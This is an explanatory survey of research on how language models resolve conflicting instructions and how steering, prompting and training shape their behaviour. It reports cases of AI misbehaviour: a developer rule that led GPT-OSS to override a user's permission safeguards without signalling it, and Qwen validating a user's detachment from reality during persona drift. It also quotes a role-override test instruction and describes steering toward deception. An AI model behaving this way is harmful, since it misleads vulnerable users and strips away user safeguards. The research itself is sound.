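In the version of their paper published in 2026, Geng and colleagues suggest that models may learn other hierarchies from pretraining, since ordinary text is full of bosses, experts and majorities. They put two conflicting constraints in one user message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern. Other prompts set a paper in *Nature* against a personal blog, or a large majority of experts against a minority. These are the shares won by the higher-ranked source, counting only replies that satisfied exactly one constraint:

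| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social cues influence models more strongly than the system and user roles do. But they also swapped which constraint came from which source, so a model that ignored the sources would again score 50%. Against that baseline, Qwen followed the CEO only slightly more often than the intern, and Claude followed the intern about twice as often as the CEO. Only GPT-4o-mini clearly deferred to the higher-ranked source in all three tests, though the majority had some influence on every model. Much of the gap between the first column and the others arises because the user's message loses its advantage when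 it contains both constraints.

An explicit ranking seems to have more effect than a hint about status. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), describing a model's partner as highly qualified produced an asymmetry of only 6% between the two, which could easily be chance. Assigning junior and senior roles and stating whose judgment took precedence produced an asymmetry of 35%.

### Where reasoning models go wrong

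Newer models handle simple conflicts much better. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) cites results in which GPT-5.4 scored above 99% on conventional tests with two levels of authority, but only 39.5% on a test with up to twelve.

Many of these models write out their reasoning before they reply, which gives researchers some evidence of what went wrong. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, sort failures by the earliest step that broke down. In the blog example, these would be:

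- **Identification:** the reasoning never mentions the ten-sentence minimum.
- **Resolution:** it mentions both limits but gives priority to the user's.
- **Realisation:** it correctly settles on ten sentences, but the reply has four.

One study tested Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 541 conflicts between instructions about things like word counts and capital letters. When the two instructions were close together, Qwen's errors came mostly from choosing the wrong instruction to follow. When unrelated exchanges separated the instructions, both Qwen and Gemma more often failed to identify the conflict. Training models to choose the right instruction would therefore fix only some of the errors. But another model classified these errors by reading each tested model's reasoning, which may not fully reflect how the tested model reached its answer.

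Models can often identify a conflict between instructions but still fail to follow the higher-priority one. In one test, the system prompt required Gemma to use only English, and the user asked for French. Gemma kept to English just 61.7% of the time, even when only one exchange separated the two instructions. But when asked whether the user's latest message conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered correctly nearly every time.

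Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to correct replies. The model drafts an answer, checks it against the higher-priority instructions and rewrites it if necessary. This cut failures on the rule-following conflicts by 81% to 99% in Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, but increased the median response time by 48%. Checking the prompt while the model drafts its answer increased the median by only 17%, but that check can't catch a draft that breaks an instruction the model had understood.

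### Changing the balance during generation

A more direct approach is to change how much each instruction contributes to the next token. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, did this without retraining the model or changing the prompt:

1. They run the model on the prompt and find its most probable first token, such as "Je" when it is about to answer in French.
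2. For each attention head, they calculate how much the system's instruction and the user's instruction each add to that token's logit.
3. In heads where the user's instruction adds more, they multiply the value vectors by 3.5 at the system's instruction and by 0.25 at the user's.
4. The model writes its reply using the altered values.

On the simple prompts from *Control Illusion*, this raised obedience to the system prompt from 6.8% to 83.5% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 10.1% to 74.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 14.2% to 83.2% in Llama-3.1-70B. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt barely changed which heads favoured the user, which may be why emphasis helped so little.

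The method doesn't teach the model who has authority, so somebody has to identify the conflicting passages and decide which one the model should follow. The same edit works for either side, and Zeng and colleagues also used it to make models favour the intern over the CEO.

Applying the edit to whole messages avoids having to find the passages, but it also weakens the user's actual question. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6. A gentler version lowered it by only 1.9 points and still raised obedience to 60.6%.

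Adding a steering vector has produced mixed results. In *Who is In Charge?*, vectors strengthened whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, and even random vectors increased compliance. Balp-Straffon and colleagues had more success with a vector built from classifiers that predicted which instruction the model would follow. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's adherence to the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%.

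### Can a written rule settle the matter?

Developers can also state a ranking in the prompt. Pandey tested this with two sources that have no agreed ranking: a saved memory of the user's preferences and a "skill", a file of procedures written by a developer. For example, the memory might say that the user deploys software to an old server, while the skill requires the new one. The user then asks only to start the deployment.

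There were 52 such scenarios, and each model attempted each one three times. The rule, placed at the top of the system context, said that the skill must take "absolute and total precedence". These are the shares of decided cases in which the skill won, without and with the rule:

| Model | Factual | Format | Procedural | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88% → 100% | 87% → 97% | 94% → 100% | 28% → 90% |
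| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% → 87% | 32% → 83% | 84% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% → 41% | 39% → 65% | 48% → 36% | 77% → 92% |

GPT-OSS followed the rule in 97% to 100% of factual, format and procedural cases, but it already favoured the skill in most of them. Llama-3.3-70B's change on format cases is better evidence that a written rule can work. That model still broke the rule in 13% of factual cases and 17% of format cases, more than the 3% to 10% in the paper's abstract. Llama-3.1-8B showed no reliable gain on factual or procedural conflicts, and its lower scores there could be due to chance.

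The permission cases show a risk of writing such a broad rule. In these cases, the user's memory forbade something the skill required, such as changing a database without approval. Adding the rule changed GPT-OSS from usually holding back to usually going ahead, even though the rule didn't mention permissions. A developer who wanted only to settle which server to use could accidentally remove a user's safeguards. The user might not find out, because 89% of all runs gave no sign of a conflict.

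The order of the two sources also mattered. Moving the skill closer to the user's request raised its share of factual and procedural cases by 6 to 28 points in all three models, but lowered its share of format cases in both Llama models.

### When a description competes with an instruction

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, asked four models to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, the model had to rate the unpleasantness of its state from 1 to 7. It could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain". The tool didn't help with the task, but ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after a model used it.

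Szeider then added a system instruction to base the ratings only on progress with the task and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. Ratings still fell after Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 used the tool, and the drops were not significantly different from those without the instruction. The results for the other two models don't clearly show that the instruction worked, because Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool altogether and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.

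Some of the fall may have other causes, since Grok's ratings also fell by 0.57 points after it used a neutral tool. Szeider didn't test the neutral tool with the added instruction. The instruction hierarchy wouldn't necessarily resolve this conflict, because tool descriptions are often in the system message and so have the same priority as the instruction to ignore their wording.

### How far training moves the balance

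Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on tasks that were easy apart from the conflict, such as following an instruction to include the word "kiwi" despite a later message opposing it. A program checked whether each reply obeyed the higher-ranked instruction. Another model wrote the opposing messages and revised them to find ones that GPT-5-Mini handled badly, so the conflicts became harder as GPT-5-Mini improved. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

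These are the scores on conflicts from outside the training set:

| Conflict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |

If we read the scores as success rates, the odds of the model obeying the system over the user rose from about 5:1 to 19:1. But the improvement didn't extend to conflicts between the system and the developer. The paper's headline average, which rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, also includes tests of deliberate attacks.

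The training barely changed science and mathematics scores, but ordinary conversation got slightly worse. The share of replies preferred to OpenAI's older o1 model's fell from 71% to 66%, and a separate measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about which instruction takes precedence before they answer. They used about 7,000 examples, and the instructions conflicted in half of them. In one conflict, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted sections, but the user asks for a plan for a cheap, healthy meal, with no special formatting.

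They also wrote a reminder that tells the model to think about how the two prompts relate and to put the system prompt first if they conflict. The table gives scores on the conflicts in IHEval, a separate test that also includes some attacks. The trained models received the reminder too.

| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and reminder | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
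| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |

Training added 17 to 23 points to the three Qwen3 models' scores, beyond what the reminder had achieved. When Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B random rewards instead, its score didn't improve, so the gain came from rewarding the right choices, not just from more training.

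In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the reminder added 20 points and training added only 1.5 more. The model could already identify which instruction should take priority, but often didn't do so without the reminder. A developer using a model like this could get nearly all of the benefit by adding a few sentences to the system prompt.

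## How does steering a model's activations compare with prompting it and with training it?

For broad traits such as extraversion, steering works about as well as prompting. It usually works worse when a reply needs particular facts or words, and strong steering damages the text. Training takes the most work, but it changes the model's default behavior, so the trait tends to remain even when a user asks the model to be itself.

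*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the three methods by what they change. Training changes the weights, prompting changes the input, and steering changes the activations while the model runs. A developer can remove a prompt or a steering vector at any time, but changes to all of a model's weights are hard to undo.

### How to make a steering vector

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They used the most common recipe, which has four steps:

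1. They wrote five prompts that called for the behaviour and five that called for its opposite or for neutral behaviour. They paired each prompt with 20 questions, giving 200 combinations.
2. They ran all of these through the model and recorded the activations at layer 15.
3. They averaged the activations for each kind of prompt and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector.
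4. While the model answered new questions, they added a multiple of the vector to its activations at layer 15.

Both averages cover the same questions, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what depends on the question and leaves the effect of the prompts. Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands. If the average is (3, 1) for sarcastic prompts and (1, 2) for sincere ones, the vector is (2, −1). Adding it at a strength of 3 turns an activation of (0, 4) into (6, 1).

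A vector made this way reflects everything the prompts changed in the model's activations, including unwanted changes. If the sarcastic prompts also make replies shorter, the vector will probably shorten replies too.

Steering vectors can also capture the effect of training. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's activations from those of a fine-tuned copy. Adding the difference to the original model reproduced a tendency the copy had learned, but adding it more strongly eventually made the text degenerate.

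### What the size of the push can show

Suppose a vector changes a model's answer to one question at a strength of 2 and its answer to a second question at a strength of 6. The model's usual answer to the second question probably had a larger lead. This comparison is reasonable because both cases use the same model, layer and vector.

Comparing steering strengths between models is much less informative. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) needed strengths of 0.7 in Llama 3.1 8B, 4.0 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 525 in Gemma 3 4B to get similar replies. This doesn't mean that Gemma's habits are 750 times as strong as Llama's, because the strength needed also depends on the scale of each model's activations and on the steering vectors.

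Steering too strongly also makes the text incoherent. In Bas and Novak's experiments, as steering strength increased, trait scores usually rose, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. If the text becomes incoherent before a trait appears, the opposing learned tendency may be very strong, or the steering vector may be bad.

Nobody can reliably predict which behaviours steering will work on. Bas and Novak expected vectors to work better when the two sets of examples differed more, but found no relationship (a correlation of −0.045 across the 50 behaviours). Using more examples did help, at least for a vegan persona, by allowing stronger steering before quality collapsed.

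### Fifty behaviours, one layer

Bas and Novak compared steering with a plain prompt that began "You are" and described the persona. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. These are the averages for four of the five categories, all in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
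| Familiar types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. The model has the knowledge, since it imitated public figures well when prompted. The name "Marie Curie" in a prompt lets the attention heads look up facts about her, but steering with an average of 100 activations may convey little more than the manner of an earnest scientist.

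Steering's small leads in the first two rows don't show that it is better, because these scores don't measure the quality of the reply, and a reply can sound neurotic without answering the question. Steered replies averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 80. However, these averages cover all the trials, which may include steering strengths well above the best one, so they may understate the quality of replies from carefully tuned steering.

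The ranking of the categories is also shaky. In the paper's separate experiment on steering strength, familiar types and matters of style reached the highest trait scores, while personality traits peaked lower. These results are hard to reconcile with the table and the explanation based on it. Bas and Novak steered only one model at one layer, and acknowledge that other layers might work better for other behaviours.

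### Broad traits and exact words

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, found a clearer pattern by asking for the same behavior at three levels of detail. The model was supposed to express autonomy at the broadest level, to do so by describing choices as its own at the next, and to use the word "self-authored" at the narrowest.

They tested personality, sentiment and features of language, such as redundancy. GPT-4.1 mini scored each reply from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores is low if any one of them is low. These are the averages over the three subjects for Gemma-2-9B:

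| Method | Broad trait | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference between averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The ordinary vector, in the third row, did as well as the prompt on broad traits but had almost no effect on exact wording. The vector in the last row, trained on pairs of matching and non-matching answers, did much better on exact wording in Gemma but scored only about 1.0 in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

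Exact wording is probably hard to produce with a steering vector because a word like "self-authored" needs to appear only once or twice, and adding the same vector at every token doesn't specify where. A prompt contains the word itself, so attention heads can copy it when it fits.

The tie on broad traits also depends on how good the prompt is. Adding three pairs of example answers to it barely changed Gemma's score, but in Qwen and Llama it made prompting score clearly higher than both vectors.

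### The same vector, first and last

Steering can also score very well on one measure and very badly on another. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct express emotions such as anger or joy. In open-ended tasks, the model described its feelings, recounted an invented memory or completed an ambiguous story, and GPT-4o named the emotion in its response. In a multiple-choice test, the model picked its own emotion from a list.

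| Method | Open-ended | Multiple choice | Fluency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 |
| Instruction with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Vector in layers 16 and 17 | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| Strong vector in all layers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuning on sample texts | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |

The strong vector had the highest open-ended score but produced poor text and usually failed the multiple-choice test. A judge can recognise anger in garbled text, but the model has to follow the question to choose an option from a list. Among the methods that kept the text readable, the prompt with examples did best. Fine-tuning on emotional texts changed the model's writing without reliably changing the emotion it chose from the list.

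The results for personality were closer. Vectors added in a narrow band of layers matched or beat the best prompt at making the model extraverted, both in its answers about everyday situations and in its writing style. But across all five personality traits tested, prompts generally did better. The models were already very agreeable, so no method could make them much more so.

Vectors controlled intensity better than prompts did. Adding "slightly" or "intensely" to a prompt only partly controlled how much emotion the model expressed, whereas increasing a vector's strength raised the emotion steadily. When the model's prompt included examples, GPT-4o gave nearly all of the model's answers about everyday situations the highest possible score for extraversion. A developer who wants a mildly cheerful assistant might therefore prefer a vector, even though it makes the text less fluent.

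### A prompt as a push that varies

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what a prompt does to the activations, and whether a vector could copy it. They had a model write a reply under an instruction such as one to flatter the user. They then ran the same reply through the model without the instruction and subtracted:

- prompt's effect at a token = activation with the instruction − activation without it

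The effect was large at some tokens and almost absent at others. It was consistently stronger at sentence markers and at what the researchers call branching points, where the reply could turn towards or away from the trait. In a made-up example, a reply could turn to praising the user at the start of a new sentence, but not halfway through the word "holidays".

An ordinary vector pushes equally hard everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte replaced this with a strength that depends on the activation at each token:

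- new activation = old activation + α × λ × vector
- λ = max(0, w·activation + b)

Here α sets the overall steering strength. The weights *w* and the constant *b* act as a small detector for tokens where the prompt would have shifted the activations. The researchers trained the detector and the vector together to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones, using only replies in which the prompt had worked.

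They tested this on three traits: evil, flattery and making things up. To make the comparison fair, they estimated how strongly each method brought out the trait when its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained, fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
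| Trained, varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained, fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained, varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength helped a lot when the researchers steered one layer. It made little difference when they steered every layer, and a fixed strength did slightly better in the smallest model. Most of the improvement came from training the vectors to imitate a prompt and applying them at every layer.

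The activation measurements suggest why. At the layer where a fixed vector was added, the steered activations were less similar to the prompted ones than unsteered activations were. In later layers, they became more similar, and the effect of steering began to concentrate at the same tokens as the effect of the prompt. The later layers seem to correct some of the crudeness of adding a fixed vector.

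Varying the steering strength mattered more on narrower targets. On AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts for each model, the all-layer method scored 0.871 out of 2 in Gemma-2-2B with varying strength and 0.783 with fixed strength, compared with 0.731 for prompting. Steering with the difference between averages scored 0.178. So whether steering beats prompting depends heavily on the steering method.

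### Why "write three sections" is hard to steer

Heyman and Vandeputte's results are more mixed than their conclusion that prompting remains stronger on complex instructions. On instructions about format, prompting beat every steering method in Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-9B, but at least one steering method beat prompting in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 85.7% and the best steering method scored 71.9%.

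Five of the twelve kinds of format instruction also included a detail that changed from prompt to prompt, such as the number of sections. A single vector for "divide the reply into sections" cannot specify how many. When the researchers left those five kinds out, their all-layer method with varying strength beat prompting in three of the four models.

That doesn't explain everything, because for several kinds of instruction, training hardly brought the steered activations any closer to the prompted ones. These prompts probably changed the activations in more than one direction, which a single vector can't reproduce, however its strength varies.

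Combining steering with prompting worked better than either alone. Adding the one-layer steering method with varying strength to the prompt raised compliance from 72.5% to 89.8% in Phi-3-mini and from 61.8% to 85.5% in Mistral-7B, but lowered coherence by 2 to 6 points.

### Is steering only a change of prior?

Bigelow and colleagues' formula treats steering as a constant added to the prior log-odds, however many examples the prompt contains. They measured only one choice, between "Yes" and "No", so they couldn't have seen variation over a long reply. A prompt whose effect varies from token to token therefore doesn't contradict their results.

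The account can explain some of the variation. If a prompt makes a model more confident that it is playing a flatterer, the next token should change only where a flatterer and an ordinary assistant would write different things, which is roughly what a branching point is. But Heyman and Vandeputte measured changes in activations, and a steady belief could have a steady effect on the activations while changing only some of the tokens.

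Instructions that specify exact words or numbers are harder to describe as shifts in a prior. If "a reply with three sections" and "a reply with four sections" were separate hypotheses, each with its own prior and vector, steering would need a new vector for every possible instruction, while a prompt would need only one word changed. Shifting a prior can describe steering between two broad ways of behaving, but prompts also supply content.

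### Can one push replace a prompt?

A system prompt appears once, at the start, while most steering methods keep pushing at every token. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, asked whether a single push could do the work of an added prompt token. An attention head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors it reads:

- output = sum of (weight × value) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose the last token of the original prompt has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and an added token has a weight of 3 and a value of 6. Together they add 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 to the top of the fraction and 1 + 3 = 4 to the bottom. Changing the original token's weight to 4 and its value to 5 contributes the same amounts without an added token.

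Zhu and Zhu proved that, under a fairly mild condition, one change to the token's activation can produce both the new weight and the new value. But the match is exact only for a particular head and for later tokens whose queries are similar enough. The error can grow as the queries change, and longer prompts are generally harder to match. The result covers one step of the computation and doesn't show that any prompt has an equivalent vector.

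They then tested brief steering on four models and five tasks. Steering for a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, sometimes for that token alone, often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less damage to the model's general abilities. It worked even when the goal was to change the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning.

This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' coin-toss experiments, in which new tosses mostly erased the effect of a single steering intervention. The difference may lie in the text that came after steering. The new tosses were evidence against the steered estimate, whereas a steered reply can contain evidence for the steered behaviour. For example, if the reasoning mentions the required format, the model can use that mention when predicting every later token.

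### Telling a sarcastic model to be itself

Maiya and colleagues compared all three methods by giving models a character and then telling them to drop it. They used 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Their training method has three stages:

1. **Constitution:** they wrote about ten first-person statements describing each persona.
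2. **Distillation:** a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered questions with the constitution in its system prompt. The smaller model answered the same questions without it. The researchers then trained the smaller model to prefer the larger one's answers.
3. **Introspection:** the newly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers trained it further on these.

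Distillation moves the effect of a system prompt into the weights, since the smaller model is never given the constitution. For comparison, the researchers put the constitution in the untrained model's system prompt. They also steered the untrained model with a vector made from replies to that prompt.

To test how firmly each persona held, they added one of eight instructions to each of 500 ordinary requests, such as an instruction to ignore any role-play and respond in line with the model's "real identity". A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas each reply showed. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, is high when it correctly labels most of each persona's replies and rarely assigns other replies to that persona.

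Personas set by system prompt were the easiest to break, and the models often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering held up much better than system prompts in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Training had the highest average score across the models, and distillation with introspection added did better than distillation alone.

A later instruction can override a system prompt because both are text, but it can't stop the software from adding a steering vector. The trained models differ from both because many of the instructions hardly required them to change. If training has made a model sarcastic, a sarcastic reply fully complies with "respond in the way you would normally".

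Only three of the eight instructions clearly asked for a different style, either neutral or that of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The reported scores are averages over all eight, so they don't show whether the trained models kept their new style under those three. The experiment is good evidence that training changed the default style, but weaker evidence that the new default persists when a prompt explicitly asks for another style.

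### What the classifier could miss

The classifier had to choose one of the 11 personas, with no option for an ordinary assistant. It also measured how recognisable a persona was rather than how well the model portrayed it, so a crude caricature could score higher than a subtle portrayal. The researchers trained it on replies from all four methods (counting distillation alone as one), which should help it classify replies from each, but they didn't compare its classifications on this test with human ratings. They acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias.

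Their steering method was also fairly basic. They tuned its strength by hand and applied it across three quarters of the layers, whereas Banayeeanzade and colleagues got their best balance of emotion and text quality by steering a narrow band of layers. Heyman and Vandeputte's trained vectors might also have worked better.

A second test put the ordinary assistant's voice into the conversation itself. The untrained model answered a question, the user said "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the next reply. These are the classifier's F1 scores:

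| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The earlier reply cued the models to keep sounding like an ordinary assistant, and introspection made them much less likely to follow that cue. But each distillation example had only one question and one answer, while the conversations in the introspection stage had ten turns. The improvement might come entirely from practice at staying in character over several turns, not from self-reflection.

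A separate model also judged which replies were more coherent. It chose the fully trained models' replies over the steered models' replies in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. It chose them over replies produced with a system prompt 89% of the time for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma, which already played these characters well when prompted.

Training also had side effects. When Maiya and colleagues trained Qwen to be loving or to promote human flourishing, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47.5%. They nonetheless report notable losses on standard tests only for the malicious persona, whose constitution encouraged misleading answers.

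## Does a system prompt lose its hold as a conversation grows?

A system prompt often loses its hold as a conversation grows, but length is only part of the reason. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to begin every reply with the letter "o". The first reply does, but the second and third don't, even though the instruction is still in the prompt.

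As a conversation grows, more text competes with the system prompt for attention, the user's messages add new cues, and each of the model's replies becomes a cue for the next. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues suspected that attention to the system prompt decays as a conversation gets longer. But messages from both sides were also accumulating, so counting rounds can't show which of these changes caused the drift.

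### Sharing attention with more text

An attention head's weights add up to 1, so the system prompt's share tends to shrink as the text gets longer. If a head gave every token equal weight, a 200-token system prompt would get 20% of its attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a text of 20,000. Suppose a developer multiplies the weight of each system-prompt token by five. The share becomes 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + the number of other tokens):

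| Total length | Share with equal weights | Share with five times the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 20% | 56% |
| 5,000 tokens | 4% | 17% |
| 20,000 tokens | 1% | 4.8% |

The larger weight raises the share at every length, but the share still falls as the text gets longer. Keeping it at 20% in a text of 20,000 tokens would require multiplying the weight by about 25.

Real heads weight tokens unequally by matching queries to keys, so a head could still put most of its weight on a relevant instruction 20,000 tokens back. Other heads favour recent text, and many put a lot of weight on the first token, which carries almost no useful information (researchers call this an attention sink). The representations of later tokens can also contain information from the system prompt, so a head can use that information without attending to the prompt itself. A head's attention to the system prompt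 is therefore a poor measure of the prompt's influence.

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured that influence more directly. Xiang gave small Pythia and Qwen2.5 models pairs of inputs that began with different prompts and continued with the same human-written text, then compared the residual streams at each position in the shared text. Any difference there had to come from the prompts.

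The difference shrank roughly as 1/t^α, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. In most layers of the trained models, α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. When α is 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter of its size each time *t* grows tenfold. In the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, attention to the prompt fell on average as it would if all tokens were weighted equally, but it varied by about 30% above and below that level.

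Xiang also proved that the difference must eventually shrink almost as fast as 1/t, or faster. But for trained models the proof gives useful limits only at lengths far beyond those in the experiments, so it doesn't explain the measured rates. The measured models had no instruction tuning, and training on long dialogues might make a system prompt fade more slowly.

### Answering only in French

Xiang tested whether more attention would help a model follow an instruction. The system prompt told instruct versions of Qwen2.5 to answer only in French, and Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores. Some boosts were constant, while others grew with the logarithm of the text's length to counter the dilution of attention.

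In single replies of 2,048 tokens, a growing boost raised the share written entirely in French from 31% to 94% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it rose from 84% to 94–100%, depending on the boost. Xiang reports no significance test for these results, but the first increase is probably too large to be due to chance.

The larger model also had eight-turn conversations in which a user kept asking, in English, for the next chapter of a story. It stayed in French throughout 78% of the conversations with no boost, 84% and 91% with two strengths of growing boost, and 84% and 88% with constant boosts of the same average strength. None of these differences was statistically significant. With 32 conversations per condition, the gap between 78% and 91% is only four conversations.

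In both tests, extra attention to the instruction helped about as much when the boost was constant as when it grew over the conversation. If dilution were the main problem, the growing boost, which was designed to cancel it, should have worked better in later turns. Eight turns may have been too few for that difference to appear.

As a side effect of the extra attention, the share of long single replies in which the larger model discussed the instruction itself in the second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this discussion was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In the conversations, where replies could end naturally, late turns contained no more of it than usual.

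### Conversations that change the model's character

A user's messages can also change how a model behaves when there is no system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under every prompt. They then averaged each model's activations over the replies that fitted a role to get a vector for that role.

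In all three models, the main direction of variation among these vectors ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the default Assistant was close to the reviewer and consultant end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation for default replies minus the average for the roles. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction as a scale, but doesn't treat it as the only true representation of the Assistant.

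Something like this axis exists before post-training. When the Gemma base model read the instruct model's replies, its activations varied along nearly the same directions as the instruct model's own. The base model therefore distinguishes the same characters, although the instruct model wrote the text.

Steering provides stronger evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from instruct models and added it to the base versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B. Given the opening "My job is to", the steered base models more often described supportive or professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and less often religious ones. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training refines a character the base model can already portray.

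To find out which conversations move a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models under test had no system prompt. They stayed in the Assistant's usual range when helping with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. They also sorted the individual messages by the position of the reply that followed:

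| Messages followed by drift | Messages that kept the model near the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on its own nature | Technical questions |
| Asking what its experiences feel like | Practical how-to questions |
| Disclosing emotional distress | Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist |
| Asking for writing in a particular voice | Requests to edit or refine a text |

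The content of the latest message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation. Drift therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on the number of turns. But the latest message also reflects the conversation so far, so this doesn't rule out an effect of earlier turns.

Drift can matter a great deal to the user. In one conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen answered cautiously at first but moved away from the Assistant end as the user pushed back. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

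### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues reduced drift with activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall below a chosen position on the axis. If *v* is a vector of length 1 pointing towards the Assistant and τ is the threshold, then:

- new stream = stream + max(0, τ − v·stream) × v

If the threshold were 3, for example, a stream at position 1 would move up to 3, and a stream at position 5 would stay where it is. Ordinary steering would push both by the same amount.

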